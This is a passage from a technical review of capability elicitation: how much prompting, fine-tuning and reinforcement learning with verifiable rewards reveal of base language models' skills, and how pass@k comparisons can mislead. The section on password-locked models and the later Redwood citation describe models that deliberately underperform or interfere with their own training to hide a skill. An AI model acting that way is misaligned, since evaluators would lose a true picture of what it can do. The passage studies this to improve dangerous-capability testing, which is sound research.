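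| LiveCodeBench v5 (competitive programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 10, averaged | 10.6 | 58.7 | Looser answer extraction for base |
| LALA (open-ended analysis) | DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 40.5 | Instructions, length limit |

In single-attempt tests, the gap between fine-tuned and prompted models is smallest on GSM8K, partly because most of the base models had little room to improve. Across all six models in *No Second Run*, the average gain was 9.7 points on GSM8K, 19.2 on MMLU-Pro, 22.4 on HumanEval and 25.5 on MATH-500. On GSM8K and HumanEval, the base models could write up to 2,048 tokens and the fine-tuned models up to 32,768, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

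Fine-tuning also brought the models closer together. On MMLU-Pro, the six base models ranged from 43.6% to 69.1%, and the fine-tuned versions from 72.6% to 82.1%. Qwen3-30B-A3B trailed Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by 22 points before fine-tuning and by 5 points afterwards. It is more likely that the older model did poorly on questions without examples than that the base scores measured knowledge alone, because a short course of identical training would be unlikely to remove most of a gap in knowledge.

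### Comparisons that favour the base model

The reversed gaps in the table all come from pass@20. Munjal and colleagues used ordinary repeated sampling for the instruction-tuned models but CoT decoding for the base models. CoT decoding starts a separate answer from each of the most probable first tokens and continues each one greedily, which guarantees 20 different openings. Since pass@20 rewards variety, part of the base models' lead may come from the sampling method. The researchers left a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

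The largest reversal, where a base model outscored its fine-tuned version, is also the least convincing. With no examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% of GSM8K and the instruction-tuned version solved about 58%, a gap of 32.7 points. With eight examples, the instruction-tuned version reached 91.5%, so it could evidently solve most of the problems, and 58% is a loose lower bound on its skill. Post-trained models also need good elicitation, and without it, further training can look harmful.

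On MedCalc, the base version was ahead in six of the eight pairs listed, including Kimi K2, where it led by 6 points. Two of the largest leads, those for Llama 3 3B and SmolLM 3B, need checking. The figures for their base versions are identical in six of the seven categories, which is very unlikely for two unrelated models and may be a copying error.

İrsoy and colleagues' few-shot comparisons on language tasks provide better evidence for small gaps. Classification and short answers leave little room for the problems base models have with longer responses.

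### Open-ended answers

In the DeepSeek V3 row, the fine-tuned model outscores the base model by almost 38 points on open-ended analysis, but the base model was given no worked examples. *The LALA Benchmark* interprets the result as evidence that post-training adds linguistic abilities one at a time. The test can't establish this, because a base model may fail to answer a question without a worked example even when it has the ability being tested.

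The benchmark's team cites earlier research that points to the same conclusion. Hu and Levy found in 2023 that models recognised grammatical distinctions more reliably than they answered explicit questions about them. With Lin and colleagues' URIAL prompt, some base models also matched their chat versions on the first turn of a conversation. Testing a similar prompt for literary analysis would show how much of the gap remains once the prompt specifies what kind of text to write.

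### Format, reliability and new skill

Fine-tuning can raise a score by teaching the model to write answers in the required form. It can also make a correct solution more likely when the base model finds it only occasionally, or teach something the model couldn't do before. The results of Hassid and colleagues for Qwen2.5-7B make it possible to separate these effects roughly. The researchers scored the base model under a strict rule for the answer's format and again under a relaxed one, and they reported how often at least one of five attempts was correct:

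| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, strict format, one attempt | 4.2 | 0.2 | 10.1 |
| Base, relaxed format, one attempt | 61.8 | 4.8 | 10.6 |
| Base, relaxed format, five attempts | 84.2 | 13.3 | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuned, one attempt | 93.6 | 47.9 | 58.7 |

On MATH-500, relaxing the format rule closes 58 of the 89 points between the first and last rows. It closes about a tenth of the gap on competition mathematics and a hundredth on programming. Reporting that fine-tuning raised the MATH-500 score from 4% to 94% would be accurate but badly misleading, because the grader could not parse most of the base model's correct answers.

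With five attempts, the base model scores within 10 points of the fine-tuned model on MATH-500, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Memorised problems could contribute to this result, given Wu and colleagues' findings on Qwen2.5 models and this test. On the harder tests, a gap of 35 to 40 points remains after five attempts. Not all of this gap can count as new skill, because the prompts contained no examples and the base model would solve more problems with more attempts. Measuring how much reinforcement learning adds beyond such rare successes would take far larger samples.

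### Training only a few parameters

One way to tell whether a model already had a skill is to limit how much fine-tuning can add to it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, reports fine-tuning only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained parameters grew. This pattern held across model families, sizes and kinds of task, and for reasoning models.

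A rough calculation shows why this is evidence of existing skill. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is a couple of lines of plain text. That is too little space for a course in algebra, so such a small change must work mainly by steering the model towards abilities that the other weights already contain.

The argument is weaker for the 95% figure because ten thousand parameters can hold 160,000 bits, or about 20,000 characters, which is enough for a fair number of rules and facts. The 50% figure is the best case, not an average. Both percentages also depend on how much new material full fine-tuning teaches, since a few parameters should recover a smaller share of the gap when it teaches a great deal.

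### Measuring how much the training taught

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure, in bits, how much information a model learns from its training data. Their starting point is that a model's loss on an answer equals the length of the code needed to send that answer to someone who has the same model. The code is shorter when the model assigns the answer a higher probability.

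Let ℓᵢ be the loss on training example i just before the model trains on it for the first time, and let L be the finished model's average loss on new examples. With n training examples, the excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

The sum is the code length needed to transmit all the training answers while the model learns from them. The term n × L is the code length that the same number of new answers would need with the finished model. The difference measures how much information from the training data the model turned into better predictions.

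Suppose two models start by guessing on a yes-or-no task, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and both end at 0.2 bits after training on 10,000 examples. The first only has to identify the task, so it stays at 1 bit for ten examples and then drops straight to 0.2. Its total excess over the final loss is 10 × 0.8 = 8 bits. The second has to learn the task and improves at a steady rate over all 10,000 examples, so its excess averages 0.4 bits and totals 4,000. A before-and-after comparison would give the same result for both.

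If the training labels are random, the measured excess stays near zero, because a model can memorise the labels but can still only guess on new examples. Learning a format causes a sharp fall in loss over the first few examples, which a tester can distinguish from slower progress on the task itself.

The measure's value depends on the training method and the order of the examples, and it can turn negative if training goes on so long that the model gets worse on new data. Because the measure averages over all inputs, skills that matter only for rare inputs contribute little. This is a drawback for safety evaluators, who may care about one unusual request in a thousand. Donoway and colleagues support the framework with proofs and simplified examples, so testers can use it to decide what to measure in a real model, but not to predict the result.

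### Training on the test task

Hassid and colleagues asked how well a model would do with the later training alone. They gave networks with random weights the same 100 billion tokens of worked solutions as the pretrained Qwen2.5 models. A third group first went through a short pretraining on 10 billion tokens of general text, less than a thousandth of what Qwen2.5 had received. The scores are for one attempt, in per cent, and the base scores use the relaxed format rule:

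| Model size and test | Base, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned from random weights | Fine-tuned after short pretraining | Fine-tuned after full pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 61.8 | 79.5 | 88.0 | 93.6 |
| 7 billion, competition mathematics | 4.8 | 27.1 | 39.2 | 47.9 |
| 14 billion, LiveCodeBench v5 | 8.8 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 60.3 |

The researchers put the deficit of the models without pretraining at 8% to 20%. These models had never been trained on ordinary web pages, yet they clearly beat base models trained on 18 trillion tokens. The short pretraining closed 25% to 84% of the remaining deficit in most cases, but made the smallest models slightly worse.

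Training could teach the model far more in this experiment than in the few-parameter one, which is why the results look opposite. Changing 100 parameters can do little except draw on existing skill, while training on a hundred billion tokens can build the skill from nothing. A high score after that much training is weak evidence that the base model already had the skill, since a network with no pretraining reaches most of that score.

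The pretrained models learned much faster at the start, which fits the view that they were partly reusing what they knew, so the result doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught them from scratch. Hassid and colleagues also chose tasks that need little world knowledge. A history exam would probably be much harder for a model that had only read solutions to programming problems.

The skill was also narrow. Models fine-tuned on mathematics did poorly at programming, and vice versa, even after full pretraining. Hassid and colleagues argue that in much of the field, when models do badly on a new benchmark, developers now assemble training data that closely resembles it. The models in their experiment had trained on the same kind of problem millions of times, but they weren't reciting answers, because the datasets had been filtered to remove the test questions.

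Models can also get this kind of training during pretraining. Records of software agents at work made up 15% of the data in the last stage of 801-30B-A3B's pretraining, and question-and-answer text made up 32% of the stage before. Developers can still call the result a base model, even though it has trained on tasks like those in the tests. A small gap between prompted and fine-tuned scores may therefore mean that a base model is easy to prompt, or that some of the fine-tuning happened during pretraining.

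### Models with a deliberately hidden skill

Nobody knows the highest score that elicitation could reach with an ordinary model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models for which they did know, by training each one to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming version, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote code like Pythia-1B's when the prompt lacked the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

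An ordinary prompt gets only the weak model's performance. That score is a valid lower bound, but the true skill is far higher. Adding solved examples would not necessarily help, because the team trained the MMLU version to answer badly even with a correctly solved question in the prompt.

Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples. The team suggests this is because a multiple-choice answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Fine-tuning on one recognisable group of problems also restored performance on others, and could even unlock skills hidden behind a different password.

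The quality of the demonstrations limited the fine-tuned model's performance. When they came from the weaker model Llama 7B, the fine-tuned model outperformed Llama 7B but stayed below its own known ceiling, however many demonstrations it received. When the task was to explain errors in code, even good demonstrations left a large gap. When the researchers could recognise good answers but not write them, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden skill if the model's first attempts were good enough to build on.

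This matters for evaluating models that may be more capable than their evaluators. If people can't write a good solution or reliably recognise one, neither kind of training is sure to reveal the skill. Unlike these locked models, a base model hasn't been trained to do badly, and a lock added by fine-tuning may be easier to undo than a weakness with another cause. The team partly addressed this by locking small models that it trained from random weights on a toy task, and the results were broadly similar.

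### When fine-tuning also misses a skill

A fine-tuned score is also only a lower bound, because it depends on the format used in training. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) illustrates this with an experiment in which the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo had to give the next move in a chess game. Some prompts gave the moves so far in one block of standard notation. Others split them into alternating messages, as if the user and the model were playing each other.

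Before fine-tuning, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% under the best prompt to a little over 25% under the worst that still produced recognisable moves. The author then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each format, using the best of several sampled moves as training data. This mostly removed the differences in results between wordings of the instructions, but not the difference between the single block and the alternating messages, although both contained the same information about the game.

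Without further fine-tuning, the completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had a lower rate of illegal moves than any of the fine-tuned chat models. Its prompt was an unfinished record of a tournament chess game, with a header naming two grandmasters. It made illegal moves about 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White. Presenting the game as a natural document improved legal play more than fine-tuning in a less natural format did.

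A commenter objected that more training might have closed the gap, and that chess is a special case because GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge number of games in this same notation. The post now has the narrower title that the commenter proposed. Both objections are reasonable, and a result from one model on chess alone can't show how common the failure is. It is still enough to show that an evaluator can't treat a model's fine-tuned score in one format as the highest it could reach in any format.

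Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives further reasons why fine-tuning might not bring out a model's full ability. A model may do better with a strategy no person would use than by imitating human demonstrations, or the training may need more examples than the evaluator has. Both problems can occur without the model deliberately interfering with its own training, which others had treated as the main concern.

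### Whether base scores predict post-trained scores

Developers who only need to choose between base models can accept a large gap if it doesn't change the ranking. In *No Second Run*, the six base models that received identical fine-tuning kept the same ranking afterwards. The rankings were based on average scores across 13 general benchmarks before fine-tuning and 13 partly different ones after.

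The ranking did not hold on five more specialised tests of long documents, factual recall and learning from context. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and 801-30B-A3B had almost the same base average (73.07 and 73.13), but after the same fine-tuning they averaged 10.5 and 28.7 on these tests. The base average evidently contained little information about the skills these tests required.

Base scores were also less reliable for choosing between versions of one model. The team saved 801-30B-A3B at many points during pretraining, lightly fine-tuned 23 of these versions and compared their rankings before and after. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings, was 0.80 for 13 versions from the first stage and 0.44 for 10 later ones. In the first group, the version with the best base score ranked third after fine-tuning, and the version that ranked first after fine-tuning had been sixth before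 it.

The later versions had base scores within 1.2 points of each other, so a little noise could easily reorder them. The team didn't repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds to measure that noise. The trend is more informative than the individual ranks. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the base average hardly changed while the average after fine-tuning rose from 70.5 to 72.9, so a developer watching only the base scores might have stopped training too early.

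Li and colleagues built a measure from pairs of responses, and it correlated strongly with models' scores after post-training. To remove easy clues, they used pairs of similar length and included one example of each of the two possible answers in the prompt. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on 92% of 100 sampled pairs. In a further test, Qwen3-4B-Base scored higher on the measure than the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and it also performed better after reinforcement learning.

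That is one successful prediction about one pair. The correlation covers models from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, and a high correlation is easier to get across that range because larger models tend to do better on most measures. But size can't fully explain it, because multiple-choice knowledge tests would then have predicted post-trained scores better than they did. Testers can use the measure to rank base models, but not to predict how many points fine-tuning will add.

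### How evaluators allow for the gap

Greenblatt and colleagues note that by 2024, major developers including Anthropic and OpenAI planned to fine-tune models as part of their tests for dangerous capabilities. The right amount of fine-tuning depends on who will have access to the model. Prompted scores may be enough if outsiders can only prompt the model, but not if its weights are open, because outsiders can then fine-tune it themselves.

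The amount of data needed to close the gap matters as much as the gap's size. Almost anyone with the weights could close it if a few demonstrations are enough, but far fewer people could if the model needs billions of tokens of specialised data. Donoway and colleagues give this as a practical reason for separating elicitation from teaching, since two models with the same prompted score can present very different risks.

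A single light fine-tuning run can still mislead. *No Second Run* tracked two models during fine-tuning and fitted each one's score with the line

score = b + k × log₁₀(N / N₀)

where N is the number of training steps so far, N₀ the number at the first measurement, b the fitted score at that point and k the gain from each tenfold increase in training. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, 801-30B-A3B scored 27.0% after 30 steps and 43.4% after 1,922. Its slope was 9.15 points. An evaluator who stopped at step 30 would have missed 16 points that more of the same training could reach.

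Qwen3-30B-A3B scored zero at every measurement up to step 120 but reached 8.8% by step 1,922. On a test of calling software functions, 801-30B-A3B started 9 points behind Qwen3-30B-A3B and finished 2 points ahead. Evaluators can therefore learn more by measuring a model at several points in training than by measuring it once. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, they have to assume that someone with a larger budget could raise it further.

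Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning for elicitation doesn't reveal what a model could do with new tools, better agent software or a very large training run. In the ASAP study, the developers' post-trained agents outscored prompted base models, and the size of the gap suggests how much an evaluator could miss by using only prompts.

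## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond what sampling finds

Some researchers think repeated sampling can show how much RLVR could improve a base model. If RLVR only makes correct answers more common on problems the base model already solves occasionally, the base model's pass@k at large k is a ceiling on what RLVR can achieve as well as a lower bound on the base model's skill.

The claim that a base model can already solve any problem RLVR enables it to solve is only meaningful with a limit on the number of samples. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so with unlimited samples any model would eventually produce every correct solution. A testable version of the claim is that the base model would solve the same problems within a realistic number of attempts, such as 1,024.

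### Curves that cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions that other teams had trained with RLVR. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, none of which had gone through supervised fine-tuning before RLVR. They drew up to 1,024 samples per problem on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competitions, and 128 on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva, a test with many physics problems.

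The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one sample, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark, usually within tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 samples. Two trained models known for strong AIME results led their base models by nearly 30 points with one sample, but the base models still overtook them.

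Curves can cross in this way if training raises the success rate on some problems and sharply lowers it on others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but pass@128 falls from 92% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training to follow the change over time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500. Scores are in per cent:

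| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the pass@1 gain came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. Further training lowered pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test by about 4 points and raised pass@1 by 3. Across six RLVR algorithms, pass@256 on this test ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%. The best was slightly ahead of the base model, so the drop in pass@256 is a tendency that depends on the algorithm and the length of training.

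On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. The trained model therefore solved no problem there that the base model had missed. The lower total alone wouldn't prove this, since the trained model could have gained some problems and lost more.

### Lucky answers and missing examples

Random guessing would find 64% of AIME answers in 1,024 attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the correct-answer solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The trained model also had 25, and 23 of them had at least one such solution.

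The AIME 2024 check first excluded 12 problems whose answers the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning. Of seven problems the base model rarely solved, five had a correctly reasoned solution, one did not, and one had a solution that skipped too many steps to judge. The trained model had a correctly reasoned solution for four of six. The GSM8K check is convincing, but GSM8K is an easy test. The AIME check covers too few problems to show how much of the base model's score at 1,024 samples is luck.

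Yue and colleagues also gave the base models no solved examples, because examples might change how a model reasons, and used the prompt from RLVR training for both versions. They noticed that the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text as a result. In the table above, Qwen2.5-7B scores 34.5% on MATH-500 with one attempt, whereas Hassid and colleagues measured 61.8% for the same model with a relaxed format rule.

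The base curves may therefore be too low. Better prompts would probably make them cross the trained models' curves at a smaller k, which would strengthen the finding that base models catch up. Better prompts would also shrink the single-attempt gain from RLVR. For the same reason, a study that finds a trained model ahead at large k has to show that it prompted the base model well.

The evidence that the base model could have written the trained model's solutions is weaker. For two AIME problems, the team measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own more typical ones. But an average over a long text can hide one rare step. If a 1,000-token solution depends on a choice with a probability of 1 in 20,000, that choice raises the perplexity by only about 1%, yet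 the base model would almost never write the solution.

### Why RLVR learns little from problems it always fails

GRPO, the algorithm in most of these experiments, draws a group of answers to each training problem and gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. It then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem.

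With a success rate of p per answer and G answers in the group, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, a group of eight samples has a 57% chance of containing at least one correct answer. If it solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts, the chance is 0.8%. During RLVR, the model therefore learns mostly from problems it already solves fairly often. Practice on those problems can also improve it on others, because it uses the same weights for all of them, so a ceiling isn't inevitable.

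Training also makes a model's answers less varied, which hurts pass@k at large k. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead, so lost variety explains only part of the gap. Researchers were still treating this loss as an open problem in October 2026, when *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) reported a change to the training method that improved pass@256 and kept single-attempt accuracy.

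A model can learn from a stronger model's solutions without first solving the problems itself. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and its curve stayed well above the base model's throughout. The proposed ceiling therefore applies to RLVR but not to fine-tuning in general.

### Counting only answers with correct reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2026) argues that correct answers reached through faulty reasoning hide a real gain from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It proposes CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K samples has both the right answer and correct reasoning. The paper used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model,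 to judge each solution several times.

The comparison was between the base model Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it by RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as in the earlier study. Under the stricter measure, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended.

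The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and there was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the Minerva problems were too unlike the training set, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The result therefore weakens the claim of a general ceiling, but it does not show that RLVR raises every score at large k.

The result depends heavily on the judge. The team read cases where the base model had reached the right answer but the judge had accepted none of its reasoning, and they agreed with the judge. A strict judge could still favour a model that writes out more of its steps.

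Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve a model's reasoning. A faulty solution that happens to reach the right answer still gets the full reward. But if sound solutions reach it more often, they get more reward on average, so training makes sound solutions more common.

Lucky answers matter less in programming, so ordinary pass@k is more informative there. The same team found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B kept a lead over its starting model on most versions of the programming test LiveCodeBench, but that starting model was not a base model because it had already been trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues got the opposite result in their programming tests, but they also started with fine-tuned models.

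### A curriculum with a few worked solutions

RLVR could also reach further if something first helped the model with problems it always fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried this in three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, which sorts the problems by difficulty.
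2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the model rarely or never solved, and the model trains on them.
3. The model goes through GRPO on problems from a chosen range of difficulty.

Across five models tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, ordinary RLVR lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. Summed over the five models, the starting models failed 538 problems in all 256 samples, and the curriculum versions solved 226 of these.

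The number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, from 538 to 350, so the curriculum versions must also have failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved. Even without training, some problems would switch between solved and unsolved from one set of samples to the next. A model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem has a 46% chance of missing it in 256 samples, and a 54% chance of solving it at least once in a fresh set of 256. The net drop of 188 is therefore a better guide to the effect of training than the 226 newly solved problems.

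Most of the five models were already post-trained, and only Qwen2.5-7B is clearly a base model. Its unsolved problems fell from 50 to 39, with 15 newly solved. Its pass@256 rose from 26.7% to 45.6% on AIME 2025 and from 94.1% to 95.9% on MATH-500.

Some of the starting scores look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to check AIME solutions, scored 0.0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. A fault in the test set-up, such as cutting off long answers, seems more likely than a complete lack of skill. The counts of unsolved problems also don't match the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores imply about 53 unsolved problems at the start, but Cai and colleagues list 86.

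The teacher's solutions also mean that the experiment did not test RLVR alone. It suggests that RLVR can build on a few dozen worked solutions, which is compatible with a limit on what RLVR can achieve without them. A useful control would be to put some of the same solutions in the starting model's prompt and sample again.

### Agents that search for information

Extra samples may not make up for too few steps within each attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent that doesn't know the film has to search for the director's name, then for the nationality. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds with at most T rounds of searching per run.

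They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, by GRPO in one version and by supervised fine-tuning in another. The table shows how many questions out of 100 each version solved at least once in 64 runs. The agents could search up to five times per run, except in mathematics, where they had no search tool:

| Type of question | Starting model | After GRPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
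| Mathematics, not in the training set | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the dependent searches, the starting model was slightly ahead with one run, at 36.3% against 33.5%. The GRPO version overtook it at around four runs and led by 4 points at 64 runs. In the mathematics experiments by Yue and colleagues, the trained model instead led at first and then fell behind.

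The difference comes from only six questions, of which GRPO gained five and lost one. If each were a coin flip, the trained agent would have an 11% chance of winning at least five. In mathematics, which the training did not cover, it gained three and lost three. The starting model was also instruction-tuned, so the result is weak evidence about base models.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RLVR expanded what the agent could do, but they attribute the gain to a shift towards strategies that the starting model already had. Both models stopped benefiting from extra rounds after two searches, and the trained model was better at turning what it found into a correct answer. Their disagreement with the idea of a ceiling is therefore partly about how to define an ability. Making a rare strategy common can let a model solve new problems within 64 attempts, and whether that counts as a new ability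 depends on how many attempts the starting model is allowed when its abilities are measured.

### Training directly from pretraining checkpoints

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies during training. They applied RLVR to these copies either directly or after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same questions. They tested the copies before this further training by prompting them with eight solved examples, the number that worked best, so poor prompting is less likely to explain the gains than in many other studies.

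Direct RLVR raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. Even for a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens, pass@1 rose from about 2% to about 18%. When fine-tuning came first, it raised pass@32 considerably, and the RLVR that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already trained the model on solutions to these questions, so RLVR refined what the model had learned instead of exploring.

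Supervised fine-tuning can't fully explain the crossing curves, because the mathematics models in the study by Yue and colleagues had skipped it too. The results may differ because Qwen's pretraining included many questions with answers, which would have had an effect similar to fine-tuning. The number of samples may also explain the difference. The base models sometimes needed hundreds of samples to catch up, so a gain at k = 32 is compatible with a loss at k = 256 or 1,024.

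The gains were also less dependable than the averages suggest. For some copies pretrained on 4 to 10 billion tokens, RLVR failed under certain random seeds, and the published scores come from the successful runs. On the harder MATH problems, direct RLVR helped, but less than the pipeline that included fine-tuning. The gains from RLVR depended heavily on the pretraining data. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text made them much larger, whereas a 4-billion-parameter model gained no more than the original.

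### Gains from badly measured base models

Some apparent gains from RLVR may come from testing the base model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers in 2025 and found that most reported lower scores for the starting models than the models' developers or standardised tests did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than a properly tested starting model. In those cases, better answer extraction, temperature settings or solved examples could have produced the same improvement without training.

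One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that RLVR works on Qwen2.5-Math-7B even with useless rewards. These are its gains on MATH-500, as Chandak and colleagues quote them:

| Reward during training | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 |
| The model's own majority answer | 26.5 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so a gain of 21 points must come from what the model already knew or from an underestimate of its starting score. The paper put that score at about 49%, while other evaluations found about 64%. Measured from 64%, the gain would be about 6 points with random rewards and 14 with correct ones. Karan and Du's results also support this explanation, since lowering the temperature alone raised this model's score by almost as much as random rewards did.

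A commenter on the LessWrong version of the critique, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, objected that a better test might raise the trained models' scores as much as the baselines'. The critics agreed that retesting both would be ideal, but they knew of no released weights for the trained models. Their evidence therefore leaves the size of the gains uncertain but does not disprove them.

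Random rewards could also have a real effect through the training algorithm. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested several algorithms on a choice between two options that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards whichever option the starting model was already more likely to choose, while a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, did not. If a model's most common answer is usually right, this drift raises its score much as a lower temperature would. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had also memorised many MATH-500 problems, which could make its most common answers unusually accurate on this test.

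*Spurious Rewards* supports the view that RLVR can work by drawing on a model's existing skill, but only for certain models. The useless rewards that improved those models often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2, so the finding can't be extended to RLVR in general.

### Whole solutions and component skills

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu argues that the effect of RLVR depends on two properties of the base model. The first, full-solution support, is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of samples. The second, primitive coverage, is how well it carries out each step when the prompt supplies the intermediate result and names the operation. Coverage for a problem is the model's success rate on the step it performs least reliably, because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution.

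If a base model has high success rates on both the individual steps of a problem and the full solution, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can make its existing solutions more common. This fits the crossing pass@k curves, where the RLVR-trained model solves more problems with few samples per problem and the base model solves more with many. If the model can do the steps but almost never completes a solution, it has to learn to combine them. If it can't do some of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

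A model can have a low pass@k on a problem and still learn to solve it through training. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It completes the solution about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 samples would almost certainly all fail. It would still solve three-step problems 12.5% of the time, which is often enough for RLVR to learn from. If training on those problems raised its success rate per step to 95%, it would complete the 20-step solution in 36% of attempts.

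Qu tested how well strong components predict learning in a small artificial task with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying the first and then the second to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem used both operations in a sequence of two to four steps.

Three small models first learned each operation separately, until they carried out both almost perfectly. Some copies also trained on 100 or 300 examples of combined sequences. All then went through the same RLVR, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The scores are pass@64 on 150 new problems, in per cent:

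| Model | Combined examples seen | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 89.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 63.3 | 99.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100 | 7.3 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 300 | 53.3 | 97.1 |

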